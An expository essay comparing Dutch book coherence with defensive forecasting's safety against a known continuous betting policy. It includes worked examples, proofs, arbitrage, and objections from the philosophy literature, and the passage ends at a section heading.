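# Choosing credences that a given betting policy cannot exploit

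## Credences as prices and policies for betting against them

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how confident someone is in a claim. One long-standing way to interpret credences is as prices. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that a person has credence 0.8 in rain if she would pay up to 80 cents for a bet that pays 1 dollar if it rains, and would also sell that bet for 80 cents. Anyone who posts prices can lose money to a clever customer, which raises the question of which credences are safe to post.

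Suppose a customer declares a betting rule in advance, and the rule is continuous, meaning that a small change in the price makes only a small change in how much the customer buys or sells. Then at least one set of credences gives the rule no profit, whatever turns out to be true. This fact is central to defensive forecasting, a family of methods for predicting events one after another, and to logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

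The result can look impossible because a forecaster seems easy to beat. Someone who bets after seeing both the forecast and the outcome wins every time, unless the forecast was exactly 0 or 1 and correct. A bettor who can't see the outcome can still do well if an adversary controls events. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer describe a construction by Philip Dawid in which the event happens if and only if the forecast is below 0.5. A bettor who buys one ticket when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise gains at least 50 cents in every round, and no deterministic forecasting method can prevent this.

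Yet Vovk and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that a forecaster who knows a continuous betting rule before posting the forecast can stop the bettor's capital from ever growing. They assume nothing about how outcomes arise. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a tutorial on these methods, points out that the guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses each outcome knowing the forecast. The forecaster in this account needs only to keep good records, not to foresee outcomes. This case differs from Dawid's because the forecaster knows the rule and the rule cannot jump from buying to selling as the price crosses 0.5.

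### Shares, worlds and profit

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). A *share* in a claim is a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. A forecaster's credence in the claim is the price at which they will buy or sell shares in it. The theory uses a single price, whereas real dealers quote a higher price for selling than for buying. A *belief state* is a finite list of claims with a credence for each.

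A *world* is an assignment of true or false to every claim. A bet on n claims depends only on the truth values of those claims, so there are 2<sup>n</sup> cases to check. Many of these may be absurd, because a world can make "1+1=2" false or make a claim and its negation both true. A *consistent* world is one that logic and the known facts allow. Garrabrant and colleagues deliberately include absurd worlds in the definition because a reasoner with limited time cannot immediately tell which assignments contain a contradiction.

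Suppose a bettor trades q shares at price p, where a positive q is a purchase and a negative q is a sale. Let w be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The bettor pays qp now and collects qw later, so the profit is

$$q \times (w - p).$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim credence 0.70 and trades shares in it at 0.70 dollars each. A share pays 1 dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The forecaster takes the other side of every bet, so the forecaster's loss equals the bettor's profit. A bettor who buys 4 shares pays 2.80 dollars, and the profit is 4 × (1 − 0.70) = 1.20 dollars if the claim is true and 4 × (0 − 0.70) = −2.80 dollars if it is false. A bettor who sells 3 shares collects 2.10 dollars and owes 1 dollar per share if the claim is true, so the profit is −3 × (1 − 0.70) = −0.90 dollars if the claim is true and −3 × (0 − 0.70) = 2.10 dollars if it is false.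 The bettor can sell shares without owning any, because a sale is a bet against the claim.

With several claims the profits add up:

$$\sum_i q_i \times (w_i - p_i).$$

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an order to buy 3 shares of one claim at 40 cents and sell 2 shares of another at 30 cents, for a net cost of 60 cents. The bettor gains $2.40 if only the first claim is true and 40 cents if both are. The bettor loses 60 cents if neither is true and $2.60 if only the second is. The *maximum profit* is the largest gain across these four possible worlds, $2.40.

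Another of their examples shows why consistency matters. The forecaster prices "1+1=2" at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader buys 4 shares of the first, sells 3 of the second and sells 1 of the third, at a net cost of 2.47 dollars. In a world where 1+1=2, the trader collects 4 dollars on the first claim and owes nothing on the second, for a profit of 53 cents if Goldbach's conjecture is true and 1.53 dollars if it is false. The trader would lose 6.47 dollars in a world where 1+1≠2 and Goldbach's conjecture is true, but no such world is consistent. These bets form a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are acceptable at the posted credences but together lose the forecaster money in every consistent world. Credences that allow no Dutch book are *coherent*, which is equivalent to obeying the laws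 of probability.

### Policies

A *policy* is a function from the posted credences to the number of shares of each claim that the bettor will buy or sell. The bettor chooses each round's function before seeing that round's credences. The function may also depend on prices from earlier rounds, which are already known when the bettor chooses it.

A simple policy for one claim is to trade 10 × (0.6 − p) shares, where p is the forecaster's credence. The bettor buys when p is below 0.6 and sells when it is above, as if the right price were 60 cents, and trades more shares the further p is from 0.6.

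| Credence posted | Shares traded | Profit if true (dollars) | Profit if false (dollars) | Maximum profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | buy 4 | 3.20 | −0.80 | 3.20 |
| 0.4 | buy 2 | 1.20 | −0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | sell 2 | −0.40 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1.0 | sell 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

A fixed policy is a fixed table that lists a trade for each credence. The bettor cannot change the table after seeing the credence, but the forecaster's choice of credence still determines which trade the bettor makes. One constant policy is to buy 4 shares at any price. Against it, the only safe credence is 1, because the bettor then pays a dollar for each share, and a share can never return more than a dollar.

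Policies can also compare prices with each other. *Logical Induction* describes a trader that compares the prices of a claim and its double negation, which have the same truth value in every consistent world. If the two prices differ by d dollars, the trader buys d shares of the cheaper one and sells d shares of the more expensive one. With prices of 50 and 60 cents, it buys a tenth of a share of one, sells a tenth of a share of the other, and is guaranteed to gain 1 cent. In general, the gain is d² dollars in every consistent world, so it is zero when the forecaster sets the two prices equal.

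A *trader* is a sequence of policies, one for each round.

### The order of moves

In a Dutch book argument, the forecaster moves first. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) describes an agent who announces betting rates and commits to accept bets of any size at those rates. A cunning bettor, who knows the rates but knows nothing about the world that the agent does not, then chooses which bets to make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the theorem behind the argument is that if betting rates break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those rates guarantees one side a net loss.

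Vovk and colleagues set out both orders as games between a Forecaster, a Skeptic who bets, and Reality, who picks the outcome. In the first game, Forecaster announces a probability, Skeptic then names a quantity, and Reality decides what happens. Skeptic starts with 1 unit of capital and must never risk going below zero. In the second game, Skeptic must announce a continuous function from probabilities to quantities before Forecaster speaks. This game also has no limit on Skeptic's losses, which makes the theorem stronger because Forecaster faces a bettor who may stake any amount. Skeptic only has to disclose the policy one round at a time, not a plan for the whole game, as *Predictions as statements and decisions* also notes for a more general version of the game.

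| | Dutch book argument | Construction with a known policy |
|---|---|---|
| First move | The forecaster posts credences | The bettor declares a continuous policy |
| Second move | The bettor picks any bets at those prices | The forecaster picks credences in reply |
| Claim | For every incoherent set of credences there is a winning set of bets | For every continuous policy there are credences at which it wins nothing |
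| What counts as winning | A profit in every consistent world | A profit in even one world |

Written out with the profit formula, the Dutch book claim is that for every incoherent p there are quantities q such that

$$\sum_i q_i (w_i - p_i) > 0 \quad \text{in every consistent world } w.$$

The other claim is that for every continuous policy Q there are credences p such that

$$\sum_i Q_i(p)\,(w_i - p_i) \le 0 \quad \text{in every world } w.$$

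In the first formula, the bettor can choose any quantities after the credences are set. In the second, the quantities are a function of the credences, and the forecaster already knows that function.

The two claims are compatible, and neither kind of safety implies the other. If the forecaster posts 0.3 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, a bettor can buy one share of each for a total of 60 cents and collect a dollar either way, so these credences are incoherent. But they are safe against a bettor whose declared policy is to trade 10 × (0.3 − p) shares of each claim, where p is the claim's price, because that bettor trades nothing at those prices. If the forecaster instead posts 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, the credences are coherent and no Dutch book exists. However, a bettor who buys one share in rain still makes 40 cents if it rains, so these credences fail the test in the last row of the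 right-hand column. Safety from a known policy is stricter than coherence because the bettor must not profit in any world, but much laxer because it covers only the bets that policy makes.

The order of moves also affects whether betting rates measure belief. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies explains how Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, meant to use bets to measure belief. A psychologist, Ms A, asks Mr B to name a betting rate on some event, and only then chooses the stake, which may be positive or negative. Gillies insists that Mr B must not know the sign beforehand, because he would name a low rate if he knew he would be betting on the event and a high one if he knew he would be betting against it. Gillies compares him to a share dealer, who gives an honest valuation only if he does not know whether the person asking wants to buy or sell.

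A forecaster who replies to a known policy has the information that Gillies withholds from Mr B, and more, because the policy gives the direction and size of the bet at every possible price. If Mr B knew that Ms A would trade 10 × (0.6 − p) shares at price p, and cared only about not losing, he could say 0.6 without considering the weather. That would ruin the psychologist's measurement, but it is how credences are chosen in the construction, so such a credence cannot be taken as a report of what its holder already believed.

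### Profit in one round and exploitation over many

Maximum profit concerns a single round. When a trader bets over many rounds, a profit in one of them is little evidence of a flaw in the forecaster, and a series of small losses for the forecaster may or may not add up to a serious one. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a long-run definition, in which a trader *exploits* the forecaster if the trader's possible gains grow without limit while possible losses stay within a fixed bound. Each day, they value the trader's total holdings in every world consistent with what mathematicians (or a computer listing theorems) have proved so far.

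Their example is a forecaster who prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader who buys one share a day. Suppose a proof arrives on day 5. The table shows the lowest and highest value of this trader's holdings, minus what the trader paid. It shows the same for a second trader, who pays 50 cents a day for one share of a claim that nobody ever proves or refutes.

| Day | "1+1=2": worst case (dollars) | "1+1=2": best case (dollars) | Unsettled claim: worst case (dollars) | Unsettled claim: best case (dollars) |
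|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −2.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | −2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 | −5.00 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 50.00 | −50.00 | 50.00 |

The first trader is exploiting the forecaster, because the trader never risks losing more than 2 dollars and makes 50 cents a day forever. The second trader's best case grows just as fast, but the worst case gets worse as it does, so this is only a growing gamble. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) has a finite version of the same test, in which a bettor discredits a forecaster by making his capital large without ever risking more than he started with.

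A trader can exploit a forecaster even if none of the trader's shares ever pays out. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of one claim at 20 cents each and 10 shares of another at 30 cents each, spending 5 dollars. At this point the trader could lose all 5. Then someone proves that at least one of the two claims is true, though neither has a proof of its own. The shares are now worth at least 10 dollars in every world consistent with the proof, so the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead on paper. If the forecaster leaves those prices in place and the trader keeps buying, the gains have no limit.

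The *tolerance* is the maximum profit that the forecaster will let the trader make in a given round. A tolerance of 1 cent in every round permits a gain of any size over enough rounds. If the tolerance is 50 cents in the first round and halves in each round after that, the trader's total gain stays below 1 dollar in every world, so the trader cannot exploit the forecaster however long the betting goes on.

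## The view that credences must be safe from every set of bets

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who independently developed the subjective theory of probability, had in mind a bettor who sees the credences before choosing any bets. Even a forecaster with coherent credences can lose money to such a bettor in some worlds, so Ramsey and de Finetti required only that no set of bets make the forecaster lose in every consistent world.

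Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability". He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", and that a cunning bettor could make a book against him (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The words "coherent" and "incoherent" come from de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), which identifies degrees of belief with betting rates.

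*Probabilism* is the view that credences ought to obey three laws: no credence is below 0, a logical truth has credence 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

### A Dutch book against 0.6 and 0.6

Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. A bettor sells the forecaster one share of each claim, collects $1.20, and later pays out $1, because exactly one of the claims is true.

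| Bettor's trade | Profit if it rains (dollars) | Profit if it does not (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Sell one share of rain at 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sell one share of no rain at 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Both together | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The bettor can sell 100 shares of each and make 20 dollars. Credences that sum to only slightly more than 1 also guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same example with credences of 0.51 and 0.51, where the sure loss is 2 cents per pair of shares.

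Ramsey's remark about the form of the options fits this case. Buying a share of no rain at 60 cents has the same result, whether or not it rains, as selling a share of rain at 40 cents. The forecaster will therefore buy rain at 60 cents, but will also sell it at 40 if someone describes the sale as buying no rain at 60.

The usual proof of the Dutch book theorem shows, for each law of probability, how a bettor can exploit prices that break it. If a bet that pays a dollar on a logical truth is priced at 90 cents, the bettor buys it and makes 10 cents. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and dollar bets are priced at 30 cents on A, 40 cents on B and 50 cents on "A or B". The bettor sells the bets on A and B for 70 cents, buys the bet on "A or B" for 50 cents, and keeps the remaining 20 cents. If either A or B is true, the dollar from the "A or B" bet covers the dollar the bettor owes.

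### The theorem and its converse in one picture

De Finetti also found a geometrical proof that covers all the laws at once, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) sets it out. In this proof, a list of credences in n claims is a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate per claim. A world is also a point, with every coordinate either 0 or 1. If the claims are rain and no rain, the consistent worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

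The coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of the consistent worlds. Mathematicians call this set the *convex hull* of the worlds. With two worlds it is the line segment between them, and with three it is usually a triangle. The weights are the probabilities of the worlds: a forecaster who gives each consistent world a probability should have, as her credence in a claim, the total probability of the worlds where it is true. In the other direction, each consistent world obeys the three laws if its 0s and 1s are read as credences, and averaging preserves the laws. (If the list omits some combinations of its claims, "coherent" means that the credences can be extended to probabilities for the missing ones.)

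Suppose the posted credences p are incoherent, so p lies outside the hull. Let c be the point of the hull nearest to p. The bettor trades as if c were the correct prices, buying c<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub> shares of each claim i and selling where that number is negative.

To see why this wins, take any consistent world w. The straight line from c to w stays inside the hull, so no point on it is closer to p than c is. After a fraction t of the way along the line, the squared distance to p is

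$$|c + t(w-c) - p|^2 = |c-p|^2 + 2t\,(c-p)\cdot(w-c) + t^2\,|w-c|^2,$$

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If the middle term were negative, it would outweigh the last term for small enough t, and the line would pass closer to p than c. So (c − p)·(w − c) is at least zero, and the bettor's profit in world w is

$$(c-p)\cdot(w-p) = |c-p|^2 + (c-p)\cdot(w-c) \ \ge\ |c-p|^2.$$

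The bettor earns at least the squared distance between p and c in every consistent world, and that distance is positive because p is outside the hull.

For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the nearest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5). The trade is the earlier Dutch book at a tenth of the size, selling a tenth of a share of each claim. The profit is 2 cents in both worlds, which is exactly the squared distance, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

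In some worlds the bettor earns more than the minimum. Pettigrew's *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) gives the example of Aarav, who is more confident that the Eiffel Tower is over 200 meters tall than that it is over 100 meters. Suppose his credences are 0.7 and 0.5. The nearest coherent point is (0.6, 0.6), so the bettor sells a tenth of a share of "over 200" and buys a tenth of a share of "over 100".

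| Height of the tower | "Over 200" | "Over 100" | Bettor's profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 200 meters | true | true | 0.02 |
| Over 100, up to 200 meters | false | true | 0.12 |
| 100 meters or less | false | false | 0.02 |

The nearest coherent point moves continuously with the credences, so a bettor could also declare this trade in advance as a policy. Only coherent credences would then prevent the bettor from profiting. The trader from *Logical Induction* that compares a claim with its double negation makes this trade at twice the size.

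The converse theorem states that coherent credences allow no Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955. As *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes, it follows easily from expectations. If p is coherent, it is an average of consistent worlds with some weights λ<sub>w</sub>. Average the profit from any trade q with the same weights:

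$$\sum_w \lambda_w\; q\cdot(w-p) = q\cdot\Big(\sum_w \lambda_w w - p\Big) = q\cdot(p-p) = 0.$$

Every set of bets has an expected profit of zero under the forecaster's credences. Profits that average to zero cannot all be positive, so no set of bets makes a profit in every consistent world.

The converse does not protect a coherent forecaster from every bet that she could lose but could not win. A forecaster with credence 0 in rain is coherent, but she would give a bettor a free share that pays a dollar if it rains. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states the converse in a form that would exclude such bets, but that form fails for credences of 0 or 1 in open claims. Ruling out such bets requires the stricter condition that the forecaster's credences come from some set of weights in which every consistent world has a positive weight.

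### Arbitrage

This theorem has a close relative in finance, the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. An *arbitrage* is a set of trades that cannot lose money and might make some. The finance theorem connects the absence of arbitrage to the existence of a single rule that prices everything in the market. With one period and finitely many outcomes, the rule is a set of positive weights on the outcomes, adding up to 1, and every asset's price, ignoring interest, must be the weighted average of its payoffs.

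Traders use this to price new assets. Suppose a stock costs 100 dollars today and will be worth either 120 or 90 dollars tomorrow. The only weights that give a price of 100 are 1/3 for the rise and 2/3 for the fall. An option that pays 15 dollars after a rise and nothing after a fall must then cost 5 dollars. If someone will pay 6 for it, a trader can sell it to them, borrow 45 dollars and buy half a unit of the stock for 50, which leaves one dollar. Tomorrow the half unit will be worth exactly what the trader owes on the loan and the option, so the trader keeps the dollar either way. The weight of 1/3 follows from the prices alone and need not match anyone's opinion about the stock, just as coherence depends on how credences relate to each other and not on how well they fit the evidence.

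Doty (2026), in *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities*, connects arbitrage to probability and to computation, with proofs verified by the proof checker Isabelle. He considers a market in bets on any logical combination of claims. In his example, A is the claim that the NASDAQ index rises 1 percent by Friday, B is the same claim about the S&P 500, and each bet pays a dollar if its claim is true. Someone offers to sell A at 40 cents and B at 50 cents, while others will pay 30 cents for "A and B" and 70 cents for "A or B". An arbitrageur buys the first pair for 90 cents and sells the second pair for a dollar. Both pairs pay 2 dollars if both claims are true, 1 dollar if only one is, and nothing if neither is, so the arbitrageur keeps 10 cents in every case.

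The prices break an identity that holds for every probability function:

$$\Pr(A) + \Pr(B) = \Pr(A \text{ and } B) + \Pr(A \text{ or } B).$$

Doty proves that this holds in general. A set of orders makes a profit in every possible case if and only if its expected profit is positive under every probability function. Proving that a strategy is an arbitrage is therefore equivalent to proving that this inequality holds for all probability functions.

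He also shows that both amount to a bounded form of *maximum satisfiability*, the problem of finding how many claims in a list can be true together. The step that makes this work is that buying a share of A at 40 cents is equivalent to selling a share of "not A" at 60 cents. The arbitrageur's four trades therefore become four sales:

| Claim sold | Price (dollars) |
|---|---|
| not A | 0.60 |
| not B | 0.50 |
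| A and B | 0.30 |
| A or B | 0.70 |
| Total | 2.10 |

The arbitrageur pays a dollar for each of these claims that is true. At most two can be true together, so the payout never exceeds 2 dollars and the arbitrageur is guaranteed a profit of at least 10 cents. In general, a strategy is safe if the largest possible payout is less than the total price of the claims. Doty proves a companion result for strategies that lose in every case, which a trader could use to look for bugs in a trading program.

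Doty calls the connection between his result and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing superficial, because asset-pricing models leave out how orders are placed and matched. A plainer difference is that he starts with one set of orders and determines whether it wins, whereas the finance theorem, like the Dutch book theorem, concerns whether any winning set exists at given prices.

Because of the link to satisfiability, checking for arbitrage can take a great deal of computation. Doty notes that the problem is coNP-hard, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. A reader's comment on the post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* gives a short demonstration. Suppose there are n claims, each joining three simple statements or their negations with "and", and a bet on each claim costs 1 dollar and pays n + 1 dollars if the claim is true. Buying every bet costs n dollars,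 so the buyer profits if at least one claim is true. The profit is guaranteed only if "at least one of these claims is true" is a logical truth, and checking that is a standard hard problem.

Checking the credences themselves is no easier. A forecaster who gives credence 1 to every claim on a list is coherent only if the claims can all be true together, so a general test of coherence would also have to solve satisfiability.

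### What coherence leaves open

Coherence rules out very little. It allows any credence from 0 to 1 in a single open claim. A forecaster in a desert who gives rain a credence of 0.9 and no rain 0.1 every morning is never open to a Dutch book, but anyone who sells the forecaster bets on rain at the matching price every day will probably make a lot of money.

This view also puts no limit on how credences change. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with observing that someone can revise their credences in any way and still be safe from a Dutch book at the new prices, as long as the new credences are coherent. Later writers added a limit by considering bets placed at different times. Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.5 in rain and plans to move to 0.6 or 0.8 tomorrow, depending on the weather report. A bettor who knows the plan can buy a share today for 50 cents and sell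 it back tomorrow for at least 60. To prevent such trades, today's credences must be a weighted average of the planned ones. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* proves this with the same geometry, using the planned credences in place of worlds.

The same substitution works for objective chances, but the conclusion is weaker. If the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, a person with credence 0.7 in heads will pay 70 cents for a share whose expected value is at most 60 cents. She loses money on average, but she may still win the bet.

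In another respect, coherence demands too much. Anyone with a credence below 1 in a logical truth is open to a sure loss, however hard the truth is to recognize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is not fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem because she has not heard that it has been proved. If someone knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which, a credence of one half seems sensible, yet it is incoherent either way. Philosophers call the ability to recognize every logical truth *logical omniscience*. No computer program can have it, because no general procedure can determine whether a given sentence is a logical truth.

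If the second law covered only tautologies, the truths that a truth table can verify, the converse theorem would fail. "If b has property F, then something has property F" is not a tautology in this sense, yet a bettor is certain to win by buying a bet on it for less than a dollar. How strong the requirement is depends on which worlds count as consistent, and any choice that makes coherence easier to achieve also allows some sure losses. Logical induction instead weakens the condition itself, requiring only that no efficiently computable trader exploit the forecaster over time.

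### Objections and replies

The proof adds up profits from separate bets. This assumes the *package principle*, according to which whoever should pay x for one bet and y for another should pay x + y for the two together. Critics reply that people do not have to value bets that way. The encyclopedia describes a person with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus home. She might risk 2 dollars on either of two bets, but not on both, because she could lose both and have to walk. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* describes someone who has bet heavily that she will buy no more bets today, and who therefore has good reason to refuse any bet, whatever her credences are.

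Defenders answer that the payoffs should be in units of value to the person rather than dollars. This deals with the bus fare example, but only by assuming that such values add up across bets. Keeping the stakes small also helps, though Ramsey noted that people may not bother with trifles. The objection matters less for a forecaster who has agreed to trade any quantity at the posted prices, because the agreement makes her profits and losses add up regardless of her preferences.

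A deeper objection is that credences and betting prices are different things. Brian Hedden argues that people should choose whatever has the highest expected value by their own credences, even if those credences are incoherent. Consider again the forecaster with 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. If she buys a share of rain at price x, her expected gain is

$$0.6 \times (1 - x) + 0.6 \times (0 - x) = 0.6 - 1.2x,$$

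which is negative if x is above 0.5. On Hedden's view she should pay no more than 50 cents for either share, and the Dutch book at 60 cents never gets started. Pettigrew concedes that this is sometimes the more sensible advice. Someone with credence 0.99 in a claim and 0.99 in its negation would be foolish to pay 98 pounds for a bet that returns 100 pounds or nothing.

Pettigrew offers two replies. The first is that both ways of setting a price are permissible, and that credences are irrational if they even permit a series of choices that is certain to lose money. He supports this by showing that an incoherent person can calculate conflicting expected values for the same bet. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but when he also considers wind, he assigns 0.2 to each of the two rainy possibilities and 0.3 to each of the two dry ones. He must pay 4 pounds for a bet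 that returns 10 pounds if it wins, and he can bet either on rain or against it. With the first pair of credences, his expected gain is 2 pounds from betting on rain and zero from betting against it. With the four finer credences, these gains are reversed.

Pettigrew also compares two people who both have credence 0 in no rain, but whose credences in rain are 0.01 and 0.99. Under Hedden's rule, both are willing to pay almost any price up to the full stake for a bet on rain, which is hard to accept for the person with credence 0.01. Pettigrew's other reply keeps expected value as the general rule and uses the ordinary link between credence and price only in a few cases that he thinks even Hedden should accept. He proves that this is enough to argue for probabilism without a Dutch book.

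Hedden's point still exposes a gap in the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who treats a bet as fair whenever its expected value is zero, with the price equal to the credence, has already assumed that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. That is a significant part of what the argument was meant to prove. A posted price avoids this problem because it is a price by definition, but then it doesn't show what the person who posts it believes.

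The simplest way to escape a Dutch book is to refuse to bet. An incoherent person may also never meet a clever bettor, or may meet a foolish one. If both shares are priced at 0.6, a customer who buys them pays 1.20 dollars for a certain dollar, and the forecaster gains 20 cents. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and points out that it seems to be as strong an argument for incoherence as the Dutch book is against it. He answers by assuming that people accept favorable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent people will then also take any sure gain on offer, so incoherence has no special advantage but still carries its special risk.

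Other defenders describe situations in which the forecaster cannot refuse bets. If she must post prices, and an opponent who wants to win as much as possible chooses the direction and size of every bet, incoherent prices are ruinous. According to the encyclopedia, this shows only that coherent prices are prudent in such situations, so it may not generalize. For example, someone forced to post a price for a statement she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood might do best to guess 0 or 1, while reasonably remaining half confident that the statement is true.

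Many philosophers therefore read the Dutch book as displaying an inconsistency and treat the lost money as only an illustration. Armendt calls the flaw "divided-mind" inconsistency, in which a person gives the same option two different values, as the forecaster does when she prices rain at both 60 and 40 cents. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether anyone bets or who wins. The reading does not cover every case, since someone who doubts Fermat's Last Theorem need not have given any option two values. David Christensen tried to remove the dependence on preferences by considering "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He argued that incoherent beliefs are defective in them and hence in everyone. The encyclopedia replies that the defect lies in the beliefs and preferences together, so it may disappear in someone with different preferences.

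## The view that credences need only be safe from a known policy

Defensive forecasting requires credences to be safe from one bettor instead of requiring them to be coherent. The forecaster knows in advance how this bettor will trade at every price. She does not have to consider what other bettors might do, or whether her credences obey the laws of probability.

### One claim

For a single claim, let S(p) be the number of shares the bettor trades at price p. Vovk and colleagues prove that if S is continuous, there is a price at which the bettor makes no profit whether the claim is true or false.

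The proof uses the intermediate value theorem: a continuous function cannot go from a positive value to a negative one without passing through zero. So if S is never zero, it is either positive at every price or negative at every price. The forecaster chooses her credence accordingly:

- If S is zero at some price, she posts that price. The bettor trades nothing, so nobody gains or loses.
- If the bettor buys at every price, she posts 1. The bettor pays a dollar for each share and gets back a dollar at most.
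- If the bettor sells at every price, she posts 0. The bettor receives nothing for the shares and may owe a dollar on each.

In all three cases the bettor's profit, S(p) × (w − p), is at most zero whether w is 0 or 1. Without continuity, a bettor could switch from buying to selling with no price at which they do neither, and the proof would fail.

Suppose a bettor thinks a share is worth 80 cents and never wants to trade more than one. The simplest rule is to buy one share at any price below 80 cents and sell one at any price above, but then the trade jumps from buying a full share to selling one at 80 cents. A continuous version is to buy 8 − 10p shares, where p is the price in dollars and a negative amount is a sale, with a cap of one share in either direction. The bettor then buys a full share at prices up to 70 cents, buys less as the price rises to 80 cents, and sells more as it rises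 further, reaching a full share at 90 cents and above.

| Credence posted | Shares traded | Profit if true (dollars) | Profit if false (dollars) | Maximum profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | buy 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | buy 1 | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | buy 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | sell 0.5 | −0.075 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 0.9 | sell 1 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
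| 1.0 | sell 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The only safe credence is 0.8. The bettor buys at any lower price, profiting if the claim is true, and sells at any higher price, profiting if it is false.

The forecaster can find this price by repeated halving, as Vovk and colleagues do in their experiments. She starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and checks what the bettor would do at its midpoint. If the bettor would buy there, she discards the lower half, and otherwise she discards the upper half. She then repeats this with the remaining half. Against the capped policy, the first five midpoints are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.8125 and 0.78125, and they close in on 0.8. Ten halvings leave an interval about a thousandth wide. If the bettor buys at every price, the midpoints climb toward 1, which is also the right answer.

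Some policies have several safe credences. For example, a bettor who trades p − 0.6 shares at price p buys more as the price rises, as if a high price were evidence for the claim. A credence of 0.6 is safe because the bettor trades nothing at that price. Credences of 0 and 1 are also safe, because the bettor gives shares away at 0 and pays full price for them at 1. The proof's rule selects 0.6, while halving leads to 0.

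The same argument works for quantities other than truth values. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be between 0 and 40 degrees, and a ticket pays a dollar per degree. The forecaster looks for a price at which the bettor stops trading. If there is none, she posts a price of 40 dollars for a bettor who always buys and 0 for one who always sells. This is one of several extensions described in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, who call the original one-claim theorem mathematically trivial. Perdomo and Recht see simplicity as an advantage of defensive forecasting, which they describe as considerably simpler than other game-theoretic approaches to prediction, including those based on fixed points. However, the general proof for several claims needs a fixed point.

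### Why prices cannot be set one at a time

With n claims, a policy Q gives a quantity Q<sub>i</sub>(p) for each claim i, where p is now the whole list of prices. If the trade in each claim depended only on that claim's price, the forecaster could apply the one-claim theorem to each claim separately. But a bettor may treat the price of one claim as information about another, so a safe price for one claim can become unsafe when the price of another changes.

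Suppose a bettor trades in rain and wind. When wind costs more than 50 cents, the bettor buys rain, and when rain costs more than 50 cents, the bettor sells wind:

$$Q_{\text{rain}} = p_{\text{wind}} - 0.5, \qquad Q_{\text{wind}} = 0.5 - p_{\text{rain}}.$$

A forecaster who corrects one price at a time never finishes. Starting with rain at 0 and wind at 1, she goes through the following steps:

| Rain | Wind | Trade in rain | Trade in wind | Correction |
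|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | buy 0.5 at 0 (unsafe) | buy 0.5 at 1 | raise rain to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | buy 0.5 at 1 | sell 0.5 at 1 (unsafe) | lower wind to 0 |
| 1 | 0 | sell 0.5 at 1 (unsafe) | sell 0.5 at 0 | lower rain to 0 |
| 0 | 0 | sell 0.5 at 0 | buy 0.5 at 0 (unsafe) | raise wind to 1 |

The last correction takes her back to the start. At every step the bettor could make 50 cents on one of the claims.

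The policy is continuous, but the safe price for rain is not a continuous function of the price of wind. It is 0 whenever the price of wind is below 0.5 and 1 whenever it is above. The forecaster therefore cannot apply the intermediate value theorem to each claim separately, and has to consider both prices together to find a safe pair of credences. Setting both prices at 0.5 is safe because the bettor then trades nothing.

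### The Fixed Point Lemma

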